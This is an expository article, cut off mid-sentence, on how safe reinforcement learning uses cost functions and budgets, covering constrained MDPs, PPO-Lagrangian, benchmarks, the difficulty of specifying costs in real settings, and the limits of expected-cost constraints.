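# Cost functions as the measure of safety in reinforcement learning: their limits and the alternatives

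## What a cost function does in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Trial and error can do damage, so safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must avoid causing harm, both while they learn and afterwards. The usual approach measures harm with a number. The environment assigns a cost to each unsafe step, and the agent must keep the total under a limit.

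### Rewards, policies and returns

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a warehouse where people also work. At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$, which includes its position and speed, the parcel it is carrying, and the positions of nearby people. It chooses an action $a_t$, such as turning left or slowing down. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each completed delivery and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a Markov decision process.

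The rule by which the robot chooses is its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network. One run of the policy, say one shift, produces a trajectory $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

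where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a delivery now. The expectation is there because both the policy and the environment involve chance.

$J(\pi)$ has no term for people, so a robot trained on deliveries alone will learn to brush past packers if doing so saves two seconds. The designer therefore adds a second signal, a cost function $c(s,a)$, which is 1 on each step the robot spends too close to a person and 0 on every other step. This yes-or-no cost is called an indicator cost. The designer also sets a budget of at most 5 such steps per shift.

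### The constrained problem

Reward, cost and budget together make a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a model whose standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The problem is to find

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, c(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big] \le d.$$

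The cost return $J_C$ is the reward return with $c$ in place of $r$, and $d$ is the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition for any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, but one is enough here.

Discounting is a poor fit for a budget like "5 steps per shift", because a close pass late in the shift would count for almost nothing. In experiments, researchers therefore often drop $\gamma$ from the constraint and add up the undiscounted cost over an episode of fixed length. The warehouse budget limits this undiscounted total.

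A limit on expected total cost is only one way to state a safety requirement, and it constrains the average over shifts, not each shift. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and count this one among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to the reward and cost returns having the same form. Both are expected sums, so if they share a discount factor, the value of a weighted combination of reward and cost equals the same weighted combination of their values. An algorithm built to maximise reward therefore needs little change to handle cost as well.

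### Why not simply subtract a penalty?

A designer could drop the constraint and include safety in the reward, giving 1 for a delivery and subtracting a penalty $w$ for each step too close to a person. However, $w$ is hard to choose.

Suppose the robot can use a short aisle full of packers, which yields 60 deliveries a shift and 40 steps too close, or go the long way round, which yields 40 deliveries and no close steps. The short aisle scores $60 - 40w$ and the long way scores 40, so they tie at $w = 0.5$. A designer who guesses 0.4 gets 40 close steps a shift, one who guesses 0.6 gets none but loses a third of the deliveries, and no guess reliably gives 5. If the company later decides that a delivery is worth 2 points, the tie moves to $w = 1$ and a weight of 0.6 now selects the short aisle, although nobody's view of safety has changed. With a budget of 5 close steps, the robot uses the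 short aisle an eighth of the time, which gives 5 close steps and 42.5 deliveries a shift, whatever the scale of the reward.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the safety level they want. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead sets the acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

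Ray and colleagues' second reason is that a fixed penalty, even a well-chosen one, shapes only the final policy and does not keep the agent within limits during training. The most common constrained methods also exceed the budget during training, which weakens this argument for constraints. Third, they conjecture that a separate cost should carry over between jobs. "Do not strike a person" applies whatever the robot is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

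They also consider an objection to using constraints. Someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward can, so constraints may only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That is fair, but they still concede the main point that the cost has to be correct, even though the constraint removes the need to guess a weight.

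### How PPO-Lagrangian finds the weight

The most familiar method for training under a budget is PPO-Lagrangian. It joins proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies, to Lagrange's old technique for constrained problems. The constrained problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and the inner minimization can lower the score without limit by raising the weight $\lambda$. If the policy is under budget, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ and only reward counts. The policy with the highest score is therefore the one that earns the most reward while staying within the budget. In practice, training cannot solve the inner problem exactly, so it alternates between small changes to the weight and small changes to the policy. *Responsive Safety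 in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) sets out the loop roughly as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and the cost of every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode to get an estimate $\hat{J}_C$, and update the weight: $\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$, where $K$ is a small step size.
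3. Update two further networks, called critics. One predicts the future reward from a state and the other the future cost. Stooke and colleagues keep them separate because $\lambda$ can change quickly, and a single critic for the mixture would have to chase it.
4. For each action taken, estimate how much more reward it brought than the policy's average in that state ($A_R$) and how much more cost ($A_C$). Combine the two as $A_R - \lambda A_C$, divided by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large weight does not produce a violent update.
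5. Make actions with a positive combined score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. PPO limits how far any one batch can push these probabilities. Then return to step 1.

Suppose the warehouse robot averaged 12 close steps per shift in the last batch, with $K = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.45$. It is 7 over budget, so the new weight is $0.45 + 0.01 \times 7 = 0.52$. Turning into the short aisle has a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 1.2. Under the old weight, this action scored $0.6 - 0.45 \times 1.2 = 0.06$, so training encouraged it. The new weight lowers the score to $0.6 - 0.52 \times 1.2 = -0.024$, so training now discourages it. (Dividing by $1+\lambda$ doesn't change the sign.) If the average then falls to 3 close steps, the weight drops to 0.50. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violating the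 constraint.

The weight on the cost tends to overshoot because it depends on the accumulated excess, so it keeps rising while the cost is above budget, even when the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the budget, the weight is too high. The policy then becomes too cautious, the weight falls, and the cost climbs again. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillation or overshoot in most of the environments they tried. They recognised the update as a pure integral controller and added the other two terms of a PID controller, a proportional term that responds to the current excess and a derivative term that responds to how fast the cost is rising. This reduced the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the update with a more elaborate controller, of which the classic and PID rules are special cases in form. The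 underlying formulation has not changed. *SGPC* (2026) adds a further constraint to the policy update, but it still starts from the same Lagrangian and lists PPO-Lagrangian alongside versions built on other standard algorithms.

### From theory to benchmarks

For a small problem with a known model, linear programming finds the optimal policy of a CMDP. Robots with continuous movements and neural-network policies are out of its reach, and it was for these that Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017. CPO has no slowly adapting price. At every update it solves a small approximate problem: improve the reward, keep the predicted cost within budget, and stay close to the previous policy. In its idealised form the cost return after an update is at most

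$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits the size of the step and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The guarantee is real but loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies the error term by 10,000.

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released at OpenAI in 2019, gave the field a shared benchmark. A simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box across a cluttered floor. The robot is Point, which slides about a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. The clutter includes hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 constrained environments. Cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact, and the experiments use a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step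 episode.

Averaged over all 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess over budget to 2.6% of what unconstrained PPO incurred, but kept only 24% of its reward. CPO kept 78% of the reward and 59% of the excess, so it did not enforce the constraint in practice. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and note that it contradicts the 2017 finding in CPO's favour. They tuned each method by hand and warn against treating the figures as the best each method can do. The average also hides PPO-Lagrangian's failure on the four-legged Doggo robot, where it stayed close to the budget by earning essentially no reward.

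*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the widely used 2019 suite. It moved the environments to maintained physics software, added new robots, camera-only tasks and multi-agent tasks, and included 16 algorithms. On tasks where a robot must run fast without exceeding a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% compared with plain PPO but earned 45% less reward. Navigation was harder, and the algorithm's final cost exceeded the budget in six of 20 tasks, reaching about 2.6 times the budget in the worst case. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the PointGoal and CarGoal tasks, which descend from the 2019 suite, with cost budgets of up to 50.

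All of these results depend on the simulator holding the exact position of every vase and angle of every joint, which lets a short piece of code compute the cost. Safety Gym returns this cost to the learner at every step, along with the observation and the reward. The cost is correct by construction because the same function scores the finished policy. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that benchmark designers tailor the reward and cost functions to the specific task.

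In a real warehouse, someone has to decide what distance counts as too close, and a sensor and program have to detect anyone within that distance at every time step. PPO-Lagrangian uses their output without checking it. If the program misses people who are crouching, the average in step 2 comes out too low, the weight falls, and nothing in the training keeps the robot away from those people.

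## Why real settings often supply no cost function

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, observe that work on constrained reinforcement learning typically assumes a known cost function or lets the simulator return the costs, while in real settings both the cost and the budget may be missing. Many machines don't have this problem, but in other cases nobody can define the harm, nothing measures it, it shows up too late or too rarely to guide training, people disagree about it, or nobody has settled how much of it is acceptable.

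### Machines with known limits

Engineers usually know how much torque a motor can take and how fast a joint may turn, and they can measure both. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) turns such limits directly into costs for Bolt, a two-legged robot. For the torque $\tau_k$ at joint $k$, the cost is

$$c_{\text{torque},k} = \tau_k - \tau^{\text{lim}},$$

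and any value above zero is a violation. The costs for joint velocity and joint acceleration have the same form. If the limit were 2.5 newton-metres, a torque of 2.7 would cost 0.2, and nobody would need to debate what that number meant. The study also constrains posture and gait, which leaves more to the designer's judgment.

Explicit limits also have a practical advantage. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with legged robots, controllers trained with constraints were easier to interpret and tune than those trained with reward penalties, because the limits are in physical units. Lagrangian methods, according to the paper, add computation because they need a separate value function for each constraint, and training becomes less stable as the number of constraints grows. One remedy is to end the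 episode with some probability whenever the robot breaks a limit. Violations then reduce the robot's expected future reward, so ordinary PPO learns to avoid them.

A robot can break safety limits even when they are easy to specify. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), which focuses on enforcing such limits, reports that a learned policy running alone on a real robot committed about 10 violations a second, mostly of torque limits. In simulated endurance tests, the policy lasted a median of 2.59 seconds before a joint went one degree past its limit, a velocity went 5% over its limit, or two parts of the robot came within a millimetre of each other. When another component corrected the policy's commands, the real robot violated only joint velocity limits.

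Data-centre cooling is perhaps the best industrial example. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on operating records and let it set the fans and water valves of cooling units in a large commercial data centre in China. The main danger is that the air reaching the servers gets too warm, and thermometers in the aisles measure exactly that. The operating limit was 25°C. A further limit, on the air leaving each cooling unit, came from the experience of on-site engineers. Both entered the reward as penalties, without a separate budget. For aisle sensors reading $T_n$ and a limit $\rho_T$, the penalty was

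$$\beta_2 \sum_n \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,T_n - \rho_T}\big).$$

Before weighting by $\beta_2$, a sensor 5 degrees below the limit adds less than 0.01 to the penalty, one at the limit adds 0.69, and one 5 degrees above it adds 5. In over 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, the policy improved the cooling system's energy efficiency by 14 to 21% and never broke a safety limit. On a test rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C, the aisle overheated under two other learning methods, so a well-measured limit does not guarantee that a method will keep temperatures within it.

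Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a project that also had good measurements, from thousands of sensors. The company still trained the policy in a simulator because learning on the live system could have breached service requirements or thermal limits.

In cases like these, replacing the explicit cost with something learned from human judgments would add error and gain little, because an instrument can measure the harm or its immediate physical cause, and someone already knows the limit.

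### Harms that nobody can define in advance

A cost function also seems easy to write for a chiller plant, which makes cold water for a building's air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane at a university and at a mixed commercial and residential building. Their system, BCOOLER, read temperatures, flow rates and equipment status every five minutes. It cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

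The difficulty was in writing down what the plant must not do. Facility managers could look at a situation and say whether it violated a constraint, but they found it very hard to list every constraint beforehand. The final specification had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. One of them was

$$t_1 \le \min\!\Big(h_3,\; 3 + \max\!\Big(h_1,\; \min\!\Big(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1 - l_1}{h_2 - l_2}(o_1 - l_2)\Big)\Big)\Big),$$

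where $t_1$ is a temperature and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values the managers chose, which could change over time. Some combinations of constraints left no permissible action at all. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that the plant's existing rule-based controller broke them as well. The team got the specification into working order, but only by going back repeatedly to the people who ran the plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the project as two field experiments of about three months each, and not as a broad, lasting rollout, so there is little evidence on how well such a list holds up over years.

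A cost function for driving is even harder to write. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that the reward for a self-driving car can be as simple as the time taken to reach the destination, while the cost has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and every other kind of unsafe manoeuvre. Even a minimum gap between cars can't be a single fixed distance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway merging, where a small gap that is safe in good weather and slow, dense traffic is dangerous in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. The designer can add terms for weather, speed and traffic, but each new term needs its own threshold, and a rule about gaps still doesn't cover swerving.

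Sometimes better physics supplies the missing definition. A planner for an off-road vehicle needs a warning before the vehicle rolls over. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one usual warning, a limit on lateral acceleration, covers a turn taken too fast but not a wheel driven hard into a bank of earth. Another rule is to keep weight on every tyre, which should prevent rollover because a vehicle cannot roll without lifting a tyre. However, many planners predict tyre load with a flat-ground model that ignores bumps. The rule is also too strict, because a tyre often lifts harmlessly on rough ground.

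Baxter and colleagues use an energy margin instead. Let $M$ be the vehicle's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ the height of the centre of mass. For each edge $i$ of the quadrilateral formed by the four tyres, let $h_i$ be the height the centre of mass would reach if the vehicle tipped until it balanced on that edge. While the vehicle has not passed that balance point, the margin is

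$$\min_i\; M g\,(h_i - h).$$

Suppose a 1,000 kg vehicle stands on level ground with its centre of mass 0.6 m up and 0.8 m in from the nearest edge. The centre of mass is 1 m from that edge, so it must rise 0.4 m before the vehicle tips over, which takes about 3,900 joules. This energy is the vehicle's margin against rollover. A wheel lifting over a rock uses up only part of the margin, which turns negative once the vehicle is rolling over. Calculating the margin in advance requires a model that predicts roll and pitch on uneven ground, which Baxter and colleagues had to build. Their planner, which uses a physical model and no reinforcement learning, had fewer rollovers than the standard approach in tests that included 9,900 simulated and 48 physical trials.

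Aggressiveness has no comparable physical formula. The designer can still define a failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, because anyone can recognise an overturned vehicle. People can also provide examples. For the off-road driving benchmark *Verti-Bench* (2025), four operators recorded four hours of successful driving, and the researchers separately saved the last ten seconds before a vehicle rolled over or got stuck. A learner could use those failure recordings to work out which regions to avoid.

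Where there are no recorded failures, people can still judge particular runs, as the facility managers did. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) considers a case where the cost function is inaccessible but an oracle correctly marks every trajectory that violates the constraint. It proves that a policy satisfies the constraint if it reproduces the unmarked trajectories and never produces a marked one. Such a policy may not exist in a given environment, and real judges make mistakes, but the result shows that a learner can do without the cost function's formula.

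### Costs that nothing can measure or compute

In other settings, designers can define the cost clearly but lack the measurements to compute it. "Never come within a metre of a person" is precise enough for the warehouse, but a robot cannot check whether it is following that rule when a shelf blocks its cameras' view.

Computation can be an obstacle even in a simulator. Chirra and colleagues argue that a driving cost must account for all the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, which can make it impractical to compute in a detailed simulation. The amount of computation depends on what the cost measures. Calculating the distance to fifty road users takes very little, but deciding whether an overtake was risky may require predicting what each of them would have done next, and training repeats the calculation over millions of steps.

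Sensor error can also change what a known limit permits. In the chiller experiments, Luo and colleagues found that thermometers drifted out of calibration and that readings jumped when technicians recalibrated them. When only one chiller ran, the readings from its outlet thermometer and the one in the shared pipe should have nearly matched, but sometimes did not. If a thermometer reads one degree low, a written limit of 10°C permits an actual temperature of 11°C.

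No instrument on an off-road vehicle measures danger in general. One substitute is to flag terrain unlike any the vehicle has driven on before, but *CUSP* (2026) notes that unfamiliar ground may be safe and familiar ground may become unsafe. Another source of information is a human supervisor, who takes over when the vehicle seems to be getting into trouble. Each intervention provides a safety label that nobody had to program, but the label arrives late by at least the time the supervisor needs to decide. At 10 metres per second, a one-second delay puts the label 10 metres past the place where the driving became unsafe. A method that treats everything before the intervention as acceptable will therefore learn to accept the unsafe driving that led to it.

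A reviewer who watches a recording afterwards can mark the earlier moment, but this takes more work. The designer can also write a rule about something the machine measures. If a warehouse robot cannot detect people around a corner, the rule "drive at walking pace near corners" is still enforceable, although it slows the robot even when nobody is there.

### Harms that appear late or rarely

Doctors can measure a patient's blood pressure every few minutes, but learn only days later whether the treatment did lasting damage. Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to medicine therefore tend to combine the outcome that matters with a proxy that is available sooner.

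*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* concerns fluids and blood-pressure drugs given during surgery. The reward is +15 if the patient has no acute kidney injury within three days and −15 otherwise. Each state subtracts a further 1.75 if mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg or 20% below the patient's baseline. Ignoring discounting, 18 low-pressure steps subtract 31.5 points, so this proxy can outweigh the kidney outcome, which makes a difference of 30. The policy could therefore favour a treatment that keeps the pressure up over one that protects the kidneys, if the two conflict.

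*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* handles this more carefully. Survival earns +1 and death −1. The intermediate rewards depend on changes in blood glucose above 180 mg/dL and in the SOFA score, which rates organ failure. Each step can contribute at most 0.10 for SOFA and 0.05 for glucose, so that these rewards do not override survival. Rewarding changes also limits how much the proxy can accumulate. If the SOFA score worsens by four points and later recovers by four, the policy loses 0.1 and gains it back, apart from discounting. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* uses the same pattern, with ±50 depending on survival at 28 days and a small penalty whenever the SOFA score rises.

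Clinicians can also write a rule for recognising bad decisions. *Smart Imitator* treats mortality as too sparse a signal to learn from. Its rule, written with the help of clinical experts, flags a decision in sepsis care as poor if the patient's SOFA score and lactate level both rose afterwards, lactate was at least 4, and mean blood pressure was outside the range of 70 to 80. The flagged decisions serve as examples of what to avoid. The rule can flag a sound decision, because some patients deteriorate whatever the treatment.

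With insulin, the measured quantity is much closer to the harm, but someone still has to choose the numbers. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* gives +0.2 for blood glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL, with the score falling to −1 below 70 or at 220 and above. A reading of 65 therefore scores the same as a reading of 30, which is far more dangerous. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* caps insulin at 90 milliunits per minute for every patient, because that was the highest rate in its data from six patients. A lighter patient might need a lower limit.

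Harms can also be too rare to learn from. Suppose the warehouse robot seriously injures someone once in 10,000 shifts, and the designer assigns a cost only to injuries. A training batch of 100 shifts then has a 99% chance of containing none. After each batch without an injury, PPO-Lagrangian would estimate the cost as zero and lower the weight on it. Assigning a cost to near misses gives the algorithm a more frequent signal, but someone must then decide what counts as a near miss.

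In all these cases the designer still knows the failure set, at least once the outcome is known. Medicine also has clinicians' rules and large records of past treatment, which can serve as demonstrations if the learner allows for the mistakes in them.

### Harms on which people disagree

Passengers want a self-driving car to be comfortable as well as safe. *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS* assesses comfort by average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and treats large values as a sign of aggressive driving. Jerk is easy to calculate, but it may not reflect what a given passenger minds.

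*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) found that people vary considerably in how they interpret the same driving preference. Two passengers who both ask for an "aggressive" style may disagree about following distance, acceleration, lane changes or overtaking. If one is comfortable with a one-second gap and the other wants three seconds, averaging their preferences gives a two-second gap that suits neither.

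Other road users also have views on what is safe. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants rated how safe they felt during merging manoeuvres with an automated vehicle. One equated safety with distance. Another objected to abrupt speed changes, which a limit on jerk would catch. A third complained that the other car seemed to waver between accelerating and stopping, which a jerk limit could miss because a car can waver without changing speed abruptly.

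Designers can reduce the disagreement by separating collisions, which everyone wants to avoid, from comfort, which still depends on individual judgment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) address constraints that are subjective or hard to state by asking people which of two trajectories is preferable and whether each is safe. People then don't have to invent a threshold, but designers must still decide whose answers to use, and a single cost function fitted to everyone's answers may not match anyone's judgment. The same problem arises with demonstrations. Liu and colleagues describe a method that first sorts trajectories by kind of driver and then infers a separate constraint for each kind.

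### A known cost without a known budget

Even if everyone agrees on what to count and the sensors count it correctly, the constrained problem still needs the budget $d$. Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows it, and say that this is typical. But Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from facility managers, even though the managers would tolerate small violations of the limits on sensor readings. BCOOLER therefore discarded every action that it predicted would break one of these limits, and the engineers made further adjustments by hand.

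Benchmarks set the cost function and its limit by convention. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) gives simulated robots a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold and allows a total cost of 25 per episode, because an earlier paper recommended that number. A shared limit makes algorithms comparable, but it is not evidence that 25 speeding steps are acceptable for any actual robot.

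An experimenter can at least measure how much each budget would reduce performance. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) does this for a system that chooses among controllers while limiting their average overshoot. Ignoring the constraint gives an overshoot of about 2.0 cm. As the budget tightens from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, the best achievable loss rises from 0.116 to 0.292, and the optimal weight on the constraint rises from 0.11 to 6.04. The last few millimetres of tightening therefore raise the loss far more than the first few. These results don't show whether the paper's main budget of 1.75 cm is safe, because that depends on what the overshoot might hit.

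A designer cannot always avoid choosing a budget by setting it to zero. Even the most cautious selection of controllers overshoots by 0.44 cm on average, so a budget of zero would rule out every policy. In the paper's other task, which limits thermal discomfort, the lowest achievable value is about 0.01 degree-hours a day and the unconstrained value is 34.9. Almost any budget in between is feasible, so feasibility does not help the designer choose one.

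People who cannot name a budget may still be able to say whether a whole run was acceptable. Low and Kumar use such labels and hide both the cost function and the budget from the learner. In their experiments, a script labelled each run by comparing its true total cost with the true budget, so someone had already chosen the budget that a human judge would have to supply implicitly. Their method also requires someone to choose what share of runs must be safe. They set it to 0.9 because requiring every run to be safe would make the policy highly conservative.

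## What a limit on expected cost cannot say

Suppose the warehouse company has solved all of these problems. It knows what counts as too close, its sensors never miss anyone, and everybody accepts a budget of 5 close steps per shift. Training still adds up the costs within each shift, sometimes discounting later ones, then averages the totals over all shifts and checks whether that single number exceeds the budget. Very different patterns of harm can produce the same number.

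### Averaging over runs

Suppose policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every run, while policy B incurs a cost of 100 in one run out of 100 and no cost in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so a limit on expected cost accepts both or rejects both. The mean cost over the worst 5% of runs distinguishes them. It is 1 for A and 20 for B, because B's worst five runs in every 100 are one with a cost of 100 and four with no cost.

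Training can produce policies like B. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) built a pendulum-balancing task in which performing well tends to raise the safety cost. They trained policies with CPO and with a Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older relative of PPO. Both methods met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Some runs were about as unsafe as those of a policy trained without a constraint.

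A limit on expected cost gives some protection against bad runs. Because the cost is never negative, the probability that a run's total cost is $k$ or more is at most the expected cost divided by $k$. With the usual Safety Gym budget of 25, at most one run in ten can have a cost of 250 or more. With an indicator cost and a budget of 0.01, at most one run in a hundred can contain any unsafe step. A small enough budget therefore limits bad runs, but common benchmark budgets are far too large to do so.

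### Adding up over time

With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ of a collision at step 0. A policy that avoids collisions for 500 steps and then collides at every step forever has a discounted cost of about 0.66, less than that of a single collision at step 0. Discounting makes sense for deliveries because people want them sooner, but people don't similarly prefer injuries to happen later in the day.

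An undiscounted total over a shift of fixed length removes this distortion, but it still does not show how the harm is distributed. In ten close steps, the robot may have passed ten people once each or crowded one person the whole time. If the tenth step near the same person is worse than the first, a cost $c(s,a)$ can reflect this only if the state records the previous nine. Other requirements concern the order of events, such as sounding a horn before rounding a corner, and need rules that refer to history.

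### Adding unlike harms

A single cost function also has to weigh different harms on one scale. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that might break a vase or hit a baby. Suppose the designer sets the cost of breaking a vase at 1 and of hitting a person at 1,000, and limits the expected cost to 25 per run. The robot may then break 25 vases in every run, or hit one person in every 40 runs on average. Raising the cost of hitting a person to a million lowers that rate to one in every 40,000 runs, but a robot that breaks fewer vases can still hit people more often and stay within the limit.

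A CMDP instead lets the designer give each harm its own cost function and budget, so that breaking fewer vases can no longer offset injuries. However, the designer must then justify two budgets, and a category such as "harm to people" has the same problem if it covers both bruises and deaths.

Trading many small harms against one large one is sometimes reasonable. Someone who refuses every such trade would have the robot smash all the vases in the building to lower the risk of hitting a person by one in a billion. Road authorities make similar trades when they set speed limits. The problem with summing costs is that it applies one fixed exchange rate between harms to every case, including cases the designer never thought about, and the total doesn't show that rate.

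### A coin flip between two routes

Suppose a robot can take a fast route, with reward 10 and cost 1, or a slow route, with reward 4 and cost 0, and that its expected cost must not exceed a budget of 0.5. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $4 + 6p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The best policy within the budget therefore chooses each route with probability 0.5 and earns an expected reward of 7.

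As with the two warehouse aisles, no fixed penalty makes this policy uniquely optimal. The fast route scores higher when the penalty is below 6 per unit of cost, and the slow route scores higher when it is above 6. At exactly 6, both routes and every mixture of them score 4, so choosing by a fair coin flip scores no better than always taking the fast route.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this happens in other simple problems too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem. Maximising a weighted sum of rewards, however, makes the agent either visit the middle as often as possible or stay in one region forever, except at the single pair of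 weights where all policies tie. This happens because any problem without constraints has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, while many constrained problems have none. Even at the right weights, where the random policy is optimal, policies that break the constraint may tie with it.

This also affects Lagrangian training. In the two-route example, the weight can keep crossing 6, switching the policy between routes each time. The average cost over training may meet the budget even when the policy at a given moment does not. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran such a method on their monitoring problem for 400,000 short runs, and it was still switching near the end, so a designer cannot simply stop training and deploy the latest policy.

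Their solution is to give the policy the current weight as an extra input and to keep updating the weight after deployment. The weight then tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that the long-run averages meet all the requirements with probability one, provided that some policy can meet them all by some margin. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 test runs met these requirements. Applied to a safety budget, though, the method lets a robot cause harm for a while and make up for it later by being careful.

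Whether a coin flip is acceptable depends largely on what the cost stands for. If a cost of 1 means a one-in-a-million chance of injury, mixing the routes just produces an intermediate risk. If it means someone gets hurt, the robot hurts someone in about half of its runs to raise its average reward by three points. A person on the fast route can reasonably ask why the robot came that way, and the only answer is that the route was chosen at random. Investigators would also find it harder to reconstruct an accident if the robot behaves differently in identical situations.

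The main problem is that a run with zero cost offsets a run with a cost of 1, which can happen without randomness. A robot that took the fast route on odd days and the slow route on even days would have the same average cost. A company that meant 0.5 as a limit on each run would reject both this policy and the random one, and settle for a reward of 4.

### Constraints on the bad runs

Several formulations keep the cost function but constrain something other than its average. Write $C$ for the total cost of one run. A chance constraint limits how often a run goes over the budget:

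$$\Pr(C > d) \le \delta.$$

With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.005$, this constraint accepts policy A and rejects policy B, whose cost exceeds 10 in 1% of its runs. But it doesn't limit how far the cost of those runs can exceed 10. With $\delta = 0.01$ it would accept B, even if each bad run had a cost of a million.

Wachi and colleagues survey a version of the constraint in which a run fails as soon as it enters an unsafe state. They describe this constraint as hard to solve directly, and most work assumes simple dynamics or uses an approximation. One approximation limits the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Meeting this limit therefore guarantees the same limit on the probability, but it can be much too strict. If a robot enters a hazard in 1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps each time, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5.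 The robot fails a limit of 0.02 on that number, even though it meets a 2% limit on the probability of entering the hazard.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account. It is the mean cost of the worst runs, and Sootla and colleagues give the formula

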